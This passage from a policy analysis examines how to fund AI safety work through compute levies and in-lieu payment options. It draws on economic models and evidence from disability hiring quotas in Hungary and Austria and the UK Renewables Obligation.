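| Before the cut | | 75% | 56% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.75 | Up 19% | 78% | 61% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | Down 16% | 72% | 51% |

The paper's first proposition is that, among identical developers, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α/β, or equivalently b > a. A sentence in the introduction reverses this condition, but the abstract and the equations agree with the proposition. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes a fall in the price of compute instead of a rise, but gives the same condition.

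The calculation assumes that developers cut both kinds of spending in proportion, which they may not do. Jensen and colleagues tested the general result numerically across a range of values but did not prove it. Some algebra supports the result for two identical developers that each carry their own risk of disaster. At any given level of safety, the best choices of S and P are both inversely proportional to the price, so a 10% higher price first cuts both by about 9%. The developers then change how they divide their compute, but this cannot reverse the direction of the effect as long as a is no more than one half and b is not negative.

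Nobody has good estimates of a and b for frontier AI. If safety and performance respond equally to compute, b exceeds a only when a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of safety by more than 1%. This could be true of systems that learn to deceive their testers, and false if more capable systems are easier to correct. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size, but it comes from 2022 chatbots and is weak evidence about today's systems.

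What a small levy is charged on may not matter much. If a 5% levy cut both kinds of spending by 5%, the odds would rise by about 1.3% with the first set of values in the table and fall by about 1.3% with the second. The model also leaves out how the government spends the money. In the second case, publicly funded research that improved every developer's odds by more than 1.3% would outweigh the harm from more expensive compute.

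Exempting safety compute would be a more reliable way to improve the levy. When only P falls, safety improves whenever b is above zero, even if b is smaller than a. But auditors would then have to separate safety compute from capability compute, which a levy on all compute avoids. In a summary, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and suggests discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. A levy that gives credit for safety work follows the same logic.

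### Moving compute abroad

A national levy gives developers a reason to use data centres in other countries. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, an American research group, makes a similar argument about proposals to end tax breaks for data centres, warning that they could drive investment overseas because they would not apply there. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the same about blocking data centres, but he also expects American demand to get them built without subsidies. These are predictions and do not measure how much compute a levy would move.

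The risk that developers will move compute abroad to avoid the levy depends on whether it applies only to compute in the country or to a developer's compute worldwide. Suppose an American developer spends $20 billion a year on compute and moves half of it abroad. A 5% levy on compute in the United States then raises $500 million from the developer, while a 5% levy on its worldwide compute still raises $1 billion. To escape the worldwide levy, the company would have to leave the country, along with its researchers. The tax authority would need records from foreign cloud providers, but it could require the developer to supply them.

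Neither version reaches a foreign developer that uses foreign compute. Such a company would gain a small cost advantage over its American rivals. If compute makes up half of a developer's costs, a 5% levy raises the total by 2.5%. A percentage charge on sales to American customers could reach the foreign company too, and Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect taxes on digital services through the seller. A sales charge would miss research, though, so it works better as an addition to a compute levy than as a replacement.

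A levy is least likely to move compute that developers have already committed to, because a developer with a contract it can't cancel has little to gain by renting the same capacity again elsewhere. New data centres are easier to place abroad, so the first year's receipts would be a poor guide to how much compute the levy would eventually move abroad.

### Who bears the cost?

The company that sends the payment may not be the one that bears the cost. In a standard market, the buyers' share of a tax is

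supply response / (supply response + demand response),

where each response is the percentage change in quantity caused by a 1% change in price. If a 1% higher price brings forth 2% more compute and makes buyers want 1% less, buyers bear two-thirds of the levy and suppliers bear one-third.

When compute is scarce, supply can hardly respond. Suppose every available chip is in use and the market price is $2 an hour. If the government charges a levy of 10 cents an hour, buyers will still pay only $2, including the levy, so the owners keep $1.90. The levy raises money without reducing the use of compute. Over several years, lower earnings would discourage owners from building more data centres, and buyers would start to bear more of the cost. Long-term contracts could delay this shift or assign any new tax to one side from the start.

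Developers would pass part of the levy on to their customers. If the developer with the $20 billion compute bill has $40 billion of sales and passes on the whole $1 billion levy, its prices rise by 2.5%. Faivre and Cen argue that this is partly the purpose of a corrective tax, since higher prices reduce demand for the activity that causes harm. Higher prices are harder to justify when customers use AI harmlessly and the danger comes from the developer's internal research.

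Economists object more generally to taxing what businesses use to produce other things, because a company that faces a tax on compute may choose a method that uses less compute but costs society more. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* calls such a tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance. The newsletter acknowledges that the tax would slow automation, which the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson considers a sensible aim. Its argument is strongest against a levy meant only to raise money. If frontier research imposes costs that developers don't pay, some reduction in compute is a benefit, but most uses of compute don't carry that risk. This is a reason to charge a low rate on a broad base, or a higher rate only on frontier developers.

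### Incumbents and universities

A levy could protect the largest developers from competition. If it applied only to new training, companies that had already trained their models would pay no levy on them, while a newcomer would pay $50 million to train an equivalent. This advantage would shrink as those companies trained their next models. Exempting chips that companies own would have a more lasting effect, because it would favour firms rich enough to build data centres.

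An allowance for smaller developers would help newcomers, but it could also reduce safety. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute for a weaker developer can bring it closer to the leader, and if safety becomes much harder as performance improves, both then have more reason to cut back on safety. But helping the weaker developer can make a safe outcome more likely when the conflict between safety and performance is mild. Their examples halve the price one developer pays for compute, so an exemption from a 5% levy would have a much smaller effect. These results are a weak argument for taxing start-ups, especially since the model leaves out the other harms of monopoly.

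Universities have a stronger claim to relief. A laboratory that rents $200,000 of chip time would pay $10,000 under a 5% levy, perhaps out of a grant for safety research. If the law exempted the first $10 million that each organization spent on compute each year, the laboratory would owe nothing, while a developer that spent $20 billion would save only $500,000 of its $1 billion levy. The exemption would remove the burden from almost every academic user and lose very little revenue from the largest developers, provided that a developer couldn't claim it again for each subsidiary.

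The allowance would be easy to apply to spending or chip-hours, because each user has a bill or a log. But a levy on chip sales would require universities to claim refunds for chips that a cloud provider bought years earlier. Universities that train models with a large company would also need a rule for dividing the compute between them, or the company could run its experiments under the university's name.

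### Legal limits in the United States

A tax raises money for public purposes, while a fee usually pays for a service or for the cost of regulating the payer. Congress can create either, but an agency that it has only allowed to charge fees can't use them to raise as much as it likes for AI research. Faivre and Cen cite the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation. A similar fee could fund inspections of AI developers, but it would be legally safer to fund a large research programme through an explicit tax.

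Some bases for a levy carry more constitutional risk than others. The Constitution requires the federal government to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, which would be impractical for AI. Taxes on owning property have traditionally counted as direct, so an annual federal charge on installed chips could be challenged on this ground. A charge on buying or using compute is more likely to count as an excise, which does not have to be divided by population. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so a levy on chip sales would probably have to exempt chips exported from the United States.

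States face limits that Congress does not. The Internet Tax Freedom Act stops state and local governments from taxing internet access, and from taxing online commerce in ways that duplicate other taxes or discriminate against it. A state tax on tokens sold online could lead to a dispute over whether the state leaves an equivalent offline service untaxed. A state tax on electricity or equipment is less likely to conflict with the Act. Ramzanali also warns that the authority for some of the AI taxes he lists is contested.

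Congress may want an agency to set the rate because compute prices change quickly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a system in which the Federal Communications Commission sets charges on telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service. The Court found that Congress had given the agency enough guidance on what the money was for and how much to collect, and that Congress did not have to fix a rate or a maximum amount. A compute levy could follow this model if the statute defined its purposes and limits, including who controls the proceeds, with similar care.

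Congress could pass a levy through budget reconciliation, but the Byrd rule restricts what that procedure can include. Senators can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its other effects, and overriding the objection takes 60 votes. A plain levy that raises billions of dollars should survive this test. A levy with a full credit for safety work is more vulnerable, because it raises almost nothing if every developer does the work. Its supporters would have to show that they expected substantial revenue, which means expecting many developers to pay rather than do the research themselves.

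## When does a payment option displace the required work?

A developer does the required safety work itself as long as the net cost of the next unit is below the in-lieu fee. Once the net cost reaches the fee, the developer pays for all the remaining units instead. A unit is a fixed amount of activity, such as one research project of a set size. Its net cost is the cost of staff time, chips and lost sales, minus gains such as a more reliable product or fewer lawsuits.

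Suppose the law requires 100 units of safety work. The first unit costs the developer almost nothing, because it was almost willing to do that work anyway, and the net cost per unit rises evenly to $10 million for the hundredth. Doing all 100 units costs $500 million. If the developer can instead pay a fee of $6 million per unit, it does 60 units for $180 million and pays $240 million for the other 40, so its total cost falls by $80 million to $420 million. The 40 units it skips would have cost it $8 million each on average.

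### When the fund can replace the missing work

The developer now does 40% less safety work than the law requires, but the fund has $240 million to spend. If outside researchers charge $8 million a unit, the fund buys 30 units and the total is 90, so the payment option has displaced ten units of required work. If they charge $6 million, the fund buys 40 units and the total stays at 100. If they charge $4 million, the total rises to 120.

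In general, if R is the number of units required, q the number the developer does, f the fee and p the price the fund pays, the total amount of work is

q + (f / p) × (R − q).

The fund receives a fee of f for each missing unit and must spend p to replace it, so the total reaches R only if p is no higher than f. The table shows the result at different fees when the fund pays $8 million a unit.

| In-lieu fee | Developer's own units | Payment | Developer's total cost | Units the fund buys | Total units |
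|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 20 | $160m | $180m | 20 | 40 |
| $4m | 40 | $240m | $320m | 30 | 70 |
| $6m | 60 | $240m | $420m | 30 | 90 |
| $8m | 80 | $160m | $480m | 20 | 100 |
| $10m | 100 | $0 | $500m | 0 | 100 |

Fees of $4 million and $6 million each raise $240 million but leave 70 and 90 units of safety work respectively, so the fund's income is a poor guide to how much work gets done. A $5 million fee would raise the most, $250 million, but leave only about 81 units.

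The $8 million row is the best case for a payment option. The country still gets its 100 units, but for $480 million instead of $500 million, because outsiders do the 20 units that would have cost the developer the most. A $6 million fee saves more money but results in ten fewer units of work, which is worthwhile only if those ten units were worth less than $8 million each.

The fund also needs time to find projects and pay for them. In Gan's model the dangerous period lasts 18 months, so a unit of safety work that arrives a year late may provide very little protection.

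### Fixing the amount or fixing the price

A legislature must set the fee before it knows what the work will cost. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) analyses a more general form of this problem, in which a regulator can either order a quantity or set a price and let producers respond. If the regulator knows everything, the choice makes no difference. In the example, an order for 60 units and a price of $6 million a unit lead to the same amount of work.

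Suppose that 60 units is the right amount at the expected cost, but every unit turns out to cost either $2 million more or $2 million less than expected. Under the order, the developer does 60 units in both cases, and the last one costs either $8 million or $4 million. Under the price, it does 40 units if costs are high and 80 if they are low. The regulator can therefore be sure of either the amount of work or the cost of the last unit, but not both.

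Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price is

σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the error in marginal cost, C″ is how much the cost of the next unit rises with each unit done, and B″ is how much the benefit of the next unit changes with each unit done. B″ is negative because each unit is worth less than the one before.

In the example, σ² is 4 and C″ is 0.1, with money in millions of dollars. If each unit is worth $20,000 less than the last, B″ is −0.02 and the price does better than the order by $16 million on average. If each is worth $300,000 less, B″ is −0.3 and the order does better by $40 million. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for planes would be efficient in the narrow sense, but too few might turn up, which would be disastrous.

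Uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula because it harms both approaches equally. Not knowing how much risk a unit of safety research removes is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer a price over an order, or the reverse.

The exception is when costs and benefits rise together. A price then makes producers cut back just when their work is most valuable. This could easily happen in AI, since a jump in capabilities might make models more dangerous and the chips for studying them more expensive.

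Weitzman also shows that prices gain an advantage when many producers have unrelated costs, because a single price leads producers with lower costs to do more and those with higher costs to do less. This advantage disappears if all their costs rise and fall together. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar chips and compete for the same researchers, so a payment option offers less here than it would in an industry with hundreds of very different factories.

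### When a ceiling on cost is worth having

A mandate with a payment in lieu combines a requirement with a price. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, developed the theory of such combinations for pollution. The government issues a limited number of tradable permits, but a firm can pollute beyond its permits by paying a fixed fee. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) explains that the fee caps the price of permits, and that pure permit trading and a pure tax are both special cases of the scheme. The first occurs when the fee is so high that nobody pays it, and the second when the government issues no permits, so every unit of pollution incurs the fee.

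Safety work could be tradable too. Suppose two developers each owe 100 units, and the hundredth unit costs the first developer $10 million and the second $20 million. If each developer's cost for one more unit rises in proportion to the units it has done, and the first can sell surplus work to the second, the price settles at about $13.3 million. The first developer does about 133 units and the second about 67. An in-lieu fee of $12 million per unit caps what the second developer will pay for surplus work. The first then does 120 units, and the second does 60, buys 20 and pays the fee in place of the last 20.

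The ceiling matters most when costs turn out much higher than the legislature expected. If costs double for the single developer in the earlier example, so that the hundredth unit costs $20 million, its bill without a payment option doubles from $500 million to $1 billion. With a fee of $6 million per unit, it does 30 units and pays for 70, and its bill rises only from $420 million to $510 million. The bill could not exceed $600 million, the fee on all 100 units.

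This protection is worth having if the cost of the work is very uncertain and the last units of work are not much more valuable than the cost the legislature had in mind. Climate policy seems to fit. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* estimates that the best tax on greenhouse gases would produce worldwide gains of $337 billion, compared with $69 billion for the best permit system, because each additional ton of emissions does roughly the same harm. Adding a fixed fee to the permits makes the result slightly better than the tax. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI safety work, which may not resemble climate policy. If the work is the last defence against a catastrophe, a missing unit could be worth far more than the fee.

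A ceiling on compliance costs may also make a law more durable. If compliance suddenly costs twice as much as expected, developers will press for a waiver, and a regulator with no other way to relieve them may suspend the whole requirement. If developers can pay a fee instead, the regulator can give them some relief and keep the requirement in place.

But the ceiling limits the developer's spending without ensuring that all the work gets done. A shortage of chips or researchers that doubles the developer's costs will probably also raise the prices the fund pays. If the fund's price doubles too, from $6 million to $12 million a unit, the $420 million it receives buys 35 units. With the developer's 30, that makes 65 units instead of 100.

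### What money cannot replace

So far, a unit of safety work bought by the fund has counted the same as a unit done by the developer. This is roughly true for some work but badly wrong for other work. Where it is wrong, the fee has to cover the cost of buying as much safety as the developer's unit would have provided, which may be much more than the fund pays for one unit.

Outside researchers usually can't study a developer's unreleased models. They can experiment on older models or ones that anyone can download, but some of what they learn won't apply to the newest systems. If a unit of work bought by the fund is half as useful as the developer's own, its $6 million price amounts to $12 million for an equivalent unit. The fund's 40 units then count as 20, and the total falls from 100 to 80. A higher fee can't make the outside work worthwhile in this case, because even the developer's most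 expensive unit costs only $10 million.

Work inside the company also has benefits that a payment doesn't provide. The fee rule already counts the financial benefits to the developer, because they lower its net cost. The developer therefore tends to keep the work that helps its products and pay to avoid work that mostly helps others. This is less of a concern because public funds are best at supporting shared research. But some benefits of in-house work reach the public too. Engineers who discover why a model deceives its testers may train the next one differently, and they are less likely to do so if an outside laboratory makes the discovery and reports it.

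A payment option most clearly displaces required work when that work is a safeguard on a running system. A program that monitors a model for sabotage has to run where the model runs. If the developer leaves it out, a fund can't buy a substitute, although the fund could pay for research on better monitors.

A few missing safeguards can also cause disproportionate harm. Weitzman describes a factory system that runs short of a specialized ball bearing. The loss can far exceed the value of the missing bearings because the machines and materials that depend on them sit idle. Similarly, a developer that secures nine of the ten places where it stores a model gets much less than nine-tenths of the protection, because a thief can still steal the model from the tenth.

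### Which duties payment could discharge

A payment option suits work that outsiders can do about as well as the developer and that still has value if some of it isn't done. Much general safety research meets both conditions, including using freely available systems to develop methods for understanding models, improving public tests, and studying how society can withstand AI failures. Training new researchers does too, since the public may lose nothing if a developer pays for ten fellowships instead of running them itself.

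Payment should not release a developer from its duty to test its own models before release, monitor them in use, protect them from theft, report incidents or fix serious flaws. European and Californian law already impose duties similar to most of these, and paying a fine does not excuse a developer from doing the work. A legislature could attach a payment option to a new spending mandate without weakening these duties.

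Another reason to treat these duties differently is that the fee requires a regulator to count the missing units, which can be hard to do. Weitzman notes that some activities are hard to measure on a continuous scale but easy to check with a pass-or-fail test, which favours a direct requirement. For example, an inspector can confirm that a developer's monitoring system is switched on and meets a standard, but it would be much harder to measure how many units short the system was.

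Research on unreleased models falls in between, because a university may have the right skills but lack access to the models. A statute could let a developer pay for this work only if the developer also gave the recipients secure access. The developer would still have to trust outsiders with its secrets, so it might prefer to do the work itself.

These distinctions are a reason not to combine every duty into one spending total. Under a single requirement of $1 billion, a developer could meet its quota with cheap general research and pay to avoid expensive safeguards, even though outsiders could have done the research and only the developer could provide the safeguards. It would be safer to require the safeguards outright and allow payment only in place of research, which would have its own spending requirement.

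### When a fee makes non-compliance acceptable

The calculations assume that introducing a fee doesn't change how people think about the duty. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested a similar assumption at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m. If parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children, but the contract specified no penalty.

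The study lasted 20 weeks in the first half of 1998. For the first four weeks, the centres only recorded late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child whose parents were ten or more minutes late. The other four made no change. The six centres withdrew the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, and all ten continued to record late arrivals until the end.

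| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals rose gradually to an average of 12.3 a week in the fine's first month, and did not fall back when the fine ended. The 10-shekel fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. It was also about what a babysitter would have charged for the same time, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late. The money went to the centre's owner, and the teacher who stayed late received nothing extra.

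Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that before the fine, parents who were often late might have feared a worse penalty, such as losing their child's place. In their account, once the centre charged 10 shekels and did nothing else, parents concluded that this was the worst that would happen, and they had no reason to change their minds when the fine was removed. Another common interpretation is that parents stopped feeling guilty about imposing on the teacher once they were paying for the time. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that all fines have this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped parents from coming late.

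The result has drawn criticism. The study was small, and two of the original 12 centres dropped out of the analysis because their records were incomplete. For *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) adopted design changes suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein and repeated the experiment in ten centres. They recorded each family separately and got the managers' permission for Rubinstein to call and ask about the experiment. Lateness again rose in the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among the families that had been late most often before the fine. This supports the original finding, but the follow-up is a short unpublished draft by the same researchers.

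Later survey experiments found the opposite. In an online survey about a day-care centre, people said that a fine would make them less likely to be late, and their answers returned to the original level once the fine was removed. A similar survey about income tax gave the same result. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do, so these results don't refute the field experiments, but they make it unsafe to assume that a fee will generally increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage.

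Companies may respond differently from parents, since managers have to justify large costs to shareholders. But whether a payment is legally a fine or a fee could affect them too. Suppose a developer expects each unit of required work it skips to bring a $6 million fine and $3 million of damage to its reputation, because customers and employees dislike lawbreaking. It will do 90 of the 100 units. If the law replaces the fine with a lawful fee of the same size and the damage to its reputation disappears, it will do only 60. Requiring publication of which developers pay and how much work they skip could preserve some of the reputational pressure.

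### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to set the fee above the full cost of replacing the work, including the fund's administration and any loss of usefulness. If outside researchers charge $6 million a unit, the fund spends a tenth of its income on administration, and a bought unit is 80% as useful as the developer's own, then an equivalent unit costs about $8.3 million. A fee that only matched the researchers' $6 million price would be well short of that.

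A legislature could instead limit how much of the duty a developer can buy out. *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) proposes such a limit for emissions permits, under which firms could buy extra permits when costs were high, but only from a reserve of fixed size. If a developer owed 100 units of safety work, a cap of 20 would guarantee that it did at least 80 itself, even if the fund wasted all the money it received.

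The fee for each additional missing unit could also rise with the size of the shortfall, making it fairly cheap to skip a few units but expensive to skip most of them. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, find that rising prices help a regulator who doesn't know firms' costs, but also raise the total cost of reducing pollution because firms no longer face the same price. If the fee rises evenly from $6 million for the first missing unit to $12 million for the hundredth, a developer that is 40 units short would spend up to $8.4 million on another unit, while one that is ten units short would pay the fee of about $6.5 million rather than spend $7 million.

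The table compares these remedies for the developer in the original example, with the fund paying $8 million a unit. The last two columns show what happens if the developer's own costs double.

| Payment rule | Developer's own units | Total units | Developer's total cost | Own units if costs double | Total cost if costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of $6m | 60 | 90 | $420m | 30 | $510m |
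| Fee of $9m | 90 | 101 | $495m | 45 | $698m |
| Fee of $6m for at most 20 units | 80 | 95 | $440m | 80 | $760m |
| Fee rising from $6m to $12m | 75 | 96 | $450m | 46 | $623m |

The $9 million fee preserves the most work when costs are as expected. The cap preserves the most in-house work when costs double, but it gives the developer the least protection from higher costs. The rising fee is a compromise whose main advantage is that it depends less on the legislature choosing one number correctly.

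When developers pay in compute, as with the donations in the AI Futures Project's plan, the fee rises and falls with the market price of chip time. If the chip time for one unit would earn $9 million from customers, the developer would do 90 units itself and donate enough chip time for ten. If the price of chip time rose by 30%, a donation would cost the developer $11.7 million a unit without any change in the law, while a cash fee would stay the same and buy less. Payment in compute therefore does not cap the developer's costs during a chip shortage. It also suits large experiments better than fellowships or policy research, which use few chips.

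For research that outsiders can do well, the safest design is probably a cap and a fee equal to the fund's actual replacement cost. In the example, a cap of 20 units and a fee of $8 million preserve all 100 units and cost the developer $480 million. If the developer's costs double, it still has to do 80 units and its bill rises to $800 million, $200 million less than without a payment option. The regulator would have to update the fee using the prices the fund has recently paid. If the fund has bought too little comparable work to establish a price, the law should start with a very small cap or no payment option at all.

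## What happened in schemes where firms could pay instead of complying?

Many countries require larger employers to hire a minimum share of disabled workers or pay a fee for each worker they fall short. Since 2002 the United Kingdom has also required electricity suppliers to back part of their sales with renewable power or pay for the shortfall. Economists can measure the effect of an employment quota by comparing firms just above the size threshold with firms just below it. The British scheme has no such comparison group, but its regulator has published detailed accounts of which suppliers complied, which paid, and which went bankrupt before doing either.

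### A fee higher than the wage

Hungary introduced a disability employment quota in 1991. Employers with at least 20 staff had to fill 5% of their jobs with disabled people or pay 174,000 forints (about $840) a year for each worker they fell short. In January 2010 the government raised the fee to 964,000 forints (about $4,635) but did not change the rest of the rule. *The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota* (Krekó and Telegdy, 2022) uses company tax records to study the effect of the increase.

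A firm with 20 employees had to employ one disabled worker, and hiring someone for 20 hours a week at the minimum wage met the requirement. The new fee was 1.7 times what such a worker cost, so hiring one would have saved the firm about 40% of the fee even if the worker did no work. If firms had compared only wages with the fee, nearly all of them should have complied.

Employers under the quota needed about 74,000 disabled workers but had fewer than 19,500, or 26%. Revenue from the fee they could pay instead rose from 0.06% of GDP in 2009 to 0.24% in 2011. Corporate income tax raised about 2% of GDP in 2011.

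The fee still led firms to employ more disabled workers. In 2008, firms just above 20 employees had no more disabled workers than expected for their size. In 2010 and 2011, they had 25 to 29 more per 100 firms. That was a large increase relative to firms just below the threshold, which had about eight disabled workers per 100 firms, but it filled only about a quarter of the jobs that firms at the threshold were required to provide.

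The timing supports this estimate. A smaller effect, 11 workers per 100 firms, appeared in 2009, after the government had announced the new fee but before anyone had to pay it. In 2012 the government raised the threshold to 25 employees. The jump at 20 disappeared, and a new one of about the same size appeared at 25. The new jump had fallen to between 12 and 15 workers per 100 firms by 2013 and 2014. By then the government had tightened the test for disability, so fewer people qualified, and had raised the minimum wage, which made the fee smaller relative to pay.

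### Why firms paid anyway

Krekó and Telegdy argue that a firm hires a disabled worker if the net cost is no higher than the fee, the same rule that applies to a developer facing an in-lieu fee. The net cost is the wage plus a fixed cost of hiring, which includes finding a suitable person and adapting the workplace, minus the value of the worker's output. The cheapest qualifying worker cost about $2,700 a year and the fee was $4,635, so a firm that expected no output from the worker would still hire if the fixed cost came to less than about $1,900 a year. Firms that paid the fee must have expected higher costs than that, failed to find anyone at the minimum wage, or feared that the worker would disrupt other staff or annoy them by being idle.

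Employers had difficulty finding disabled people to hire. Almost 800,000 Hungarians of working age described themselves as disabled in 2011, but 76% neither had a job nor wanted one, and 18% were already employed. That left about 48,000 looking for work, fewer than the 54,500 jobs that employers had to fill. Some of the 48,000 would also have lacked the official certificate needed to count toward the requirement.

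The fee's effect varied by region as this explanation predicts. It led to about 40 extra workers per 100 firms in counties where disabled people made up an average of 15% of the working-age population, compared with 18 in counties where they made up 7%.

The wages a firm paid mattered about as much as supply. Firms that paid below-average wages took on 39 extra workers per 100 firms, compared with 15 for firms that paid above-average wages. The fee was the same for both, so it was a smaller share of a high-wage firm's costs. Few AI developers would notice a fee based on ordinary salaries. Setting the fee as a share of the developer's own research costs would avoid this problem.

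Among countries that require employers to hire disabled people or pay a fee, higher fees do not go with higher compliance. The typical fee is between 0.25% and 1% of average payroll, and employers in several Western European countries fill 50% to 64% of the required jobs. In Hungary and Poland, the fee was about 2% of payroll, and employers filled 26% and about 30% of the required jobs. This does not mean that high fees discourage hiring, since Hungary probably raised its fee because so few disabled people had jobs.

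### A small fee in Austria

Austria requires firms to employ one disabled worker for every 25 other employees. Around 2000, firms paid €150 a month for each disabled worker they were short, about 8% of the median wage at firms near that threshold. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?*, matched social security records with the official register of disabled people and estimated that the fee led to five extra disabled workers per 100 firms at the threshold. The published version, *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?* (2013), revised the estimate to four, a 12% increase in disabled workers at those firms.

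The Hungarian effect was four to seven times as large, at 16 to 29 workers per 100 firms allowing for uncertainty. But Hungary's fee was also about four times as large relative to wages, at 31% of the cost of an average full-time employee. Firms seem to have responded roughly in proportion to the fee, though two countries are too few to establish a rule. Studies elsewhere have found smaller or less certain effects. Krekó and Telegdy cite a positive effect in Japan, a small one in Spain and a limited one in South Korea, while Lalive and colleagues cite a survey of 400 small German firms in which the quota made no difference.

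Austria's law required disabled people to fill about 4% of jobs at the firms it covered, but registered disabled people made up only about 2% of the workforce, so no fee could have achieved full compliance. Lalive and colleagues describe the fee as, in effect, a tax on firms with at least 25 non-disabled workers.

According to the working paper, about half of the extra workers were already working at the firm when they registered as disabled, 42% had been working for a different firm, and only 8% had been out of work. On these figures, if a fee produced 100 extra jobs by the official count, about eight would have gone to people who had no job when they registered.

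Relabelling may not explain all of the first half, because the quota could have led firms to keep workers they would otherwise have let go. But the count could not distinguish those workers from ones who were only relabelled. A requirement to employ safety researchers would have the same weakness, since a developer could meet part of it by giving existing engineers a new job title.

Firms also responded slowly. Among growing firms that had just crossed the threshold, one in 170 met the duty in the first month, and one in 33 did after two years. Two years is longer than the dangerous period in Gan's model, so a developer that responded at this speed would still be hiring when the period ended.

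Austria spends the fee revenue on subsidies for firms that employ disabled people, including firms too small for the quota. The subsidies cover adapted workplaces, training and part of wages, and came to about €65 million in 2005. They add to the fee's incentive to hire by lowering the cost of hiring, which should help most where fixed costs are the obstacle. An AI fund could similarly pay for the secure facilities that outside researchers need before a developer will let them study its models.

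Until 1999 Austria also paid a bonus to firms that employed more disabled workers than they had to. The published study finds that the bonus slightly weakened the measured effect of the fee. One possible reason is that firms below the threshold could earn the bonus too, which would have reduced the difference between firms above and below it.

### Firms that stayed small

Some Hungarian firms escaped the duty by having fewer than 20 employees. In 2010, there were 1,152 more firms just below the threshold than expected from the usual pattern of firm sizes. This excess equalled 12% of all firms with 15 to 25 employees.

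Most of them had shrunk. Of the firms with 20 to 24 employees in 2008, 37% had dropped to between 15 and 19 by 2010, compared with 27% in the previous two years. The recession does not explain the difference, because the share of firms with 15 to 19 employees that dropped to the next size down rose by only two points, from 25% to 27%. Some firms may not have cut jobs, but instead moved staff to contractors or asked the remaining staff to work longer hours, neither of which would appear in the tax records.

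This behaviour also complicates the estimates. Firms that had no disabled employees in 2008 were more likely than others to be below the threshold in 2010. If they had stayed above it, they would probably have paid the fee, making the firms above the threshold look less compliant. Krekó and Telegdy therefore ran a simulation that moved randomly chosen firms back above the threshold, and the estimated effect fell from 25 to 29 extra workers per 100 firms to 16 or 17. The published version, *The effects of a disability employment quota* (Krekó and Telegdy, 2025), reports the same main range.

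The working paper version of the Austrian study found no sign that firms held down their size, but the published version found that firms adjusted the number of non-disabled staff. The effect on the employment of disabled people remained positive after a correction.

The Hungarian rule encouraged avoidance because the quota covered a firm's whole staff once it reached 20 employees, like a compute levy that charges for the whole of any training run above a threshold. A firm with 19 employees owed nothing, but hiring one more person cost it $4,635 a year on top of the wage. If the quota had applied only to staff beyond the first 19, the twentieth employee would have added about $230 a year.

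### The British Renewables Obligation

The Renewables Obligation covers suppliers, the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses. Under the original plan, the required renewable share would rise from 3% of sales in 2002–03 to 10.4% in 2010–11 (Ofgem, 2004). Operators of wind farms and other renewable power stations receive certificates for the electricity they generate and sell the certificates to suppliers. A supplier can present certificates to the energy regulator Ofgem, pay a fixed "buy-out price" for each one it lacks, or do some of both.

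From the start, suppliers met much of their renewable electricity duty by paying. In the first year they paid about £90 million at a buy-out price of £30 per megawatt-hour, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament. That covers about 3 million megawatt-hours. Power stations earned certificates for a little over 5.5 million, another minister told the House of Lords in Hansard (2003). Of the 38 suppliers with a duty in England and Wales, 12 used only certificates and nine only paid, according to an Ofgem factsheet (2004).

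In 2008–09 suppliers still met 34% of their obligation by paying. The table takes four later years from Ofgem's *Renewables Obligation Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Certificates presented | Share of obligation paid for | Buy-out price | Value of a certificate to a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 25.0m | 28% | £36.99 | £51.34 |
| 2015–16 | 84.4m | 0.1% | £44.33 | £44.33 |
| 2018–19 | 107.6m | 14% | £47.22 | £55.04 |
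| 2024–25 | 105.9m | 11% | £64.73 | £72.77 |

Suppliers paid mainly because there weren't enough certificates. In 2024–25 they owed 119.5 million certificates. Power stations earned 101.4 million that year, and suppliers had 5.3 million left over from the year before. Even if suppliers had used all of these, they would have been nearly 13 million short.

The size of the certificate shortage depends on how well officials predict the supply. *Calculating the level of the Renewables Obligation for 2026 to 2027* (2025) explains that the government must publish each year's requirement six months before the year begins, when nobody knows how windy it will be. In 2015–16, suppliers had 8.8 million certificates left over, which they could use to meet up to a quarter of the next year's obligation. In every year since, suppliers have paid instead of submitting certificates for between 8% and 14% of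 the total obligation, which suggests that officials have set the requirement somewhat above the expected supply.

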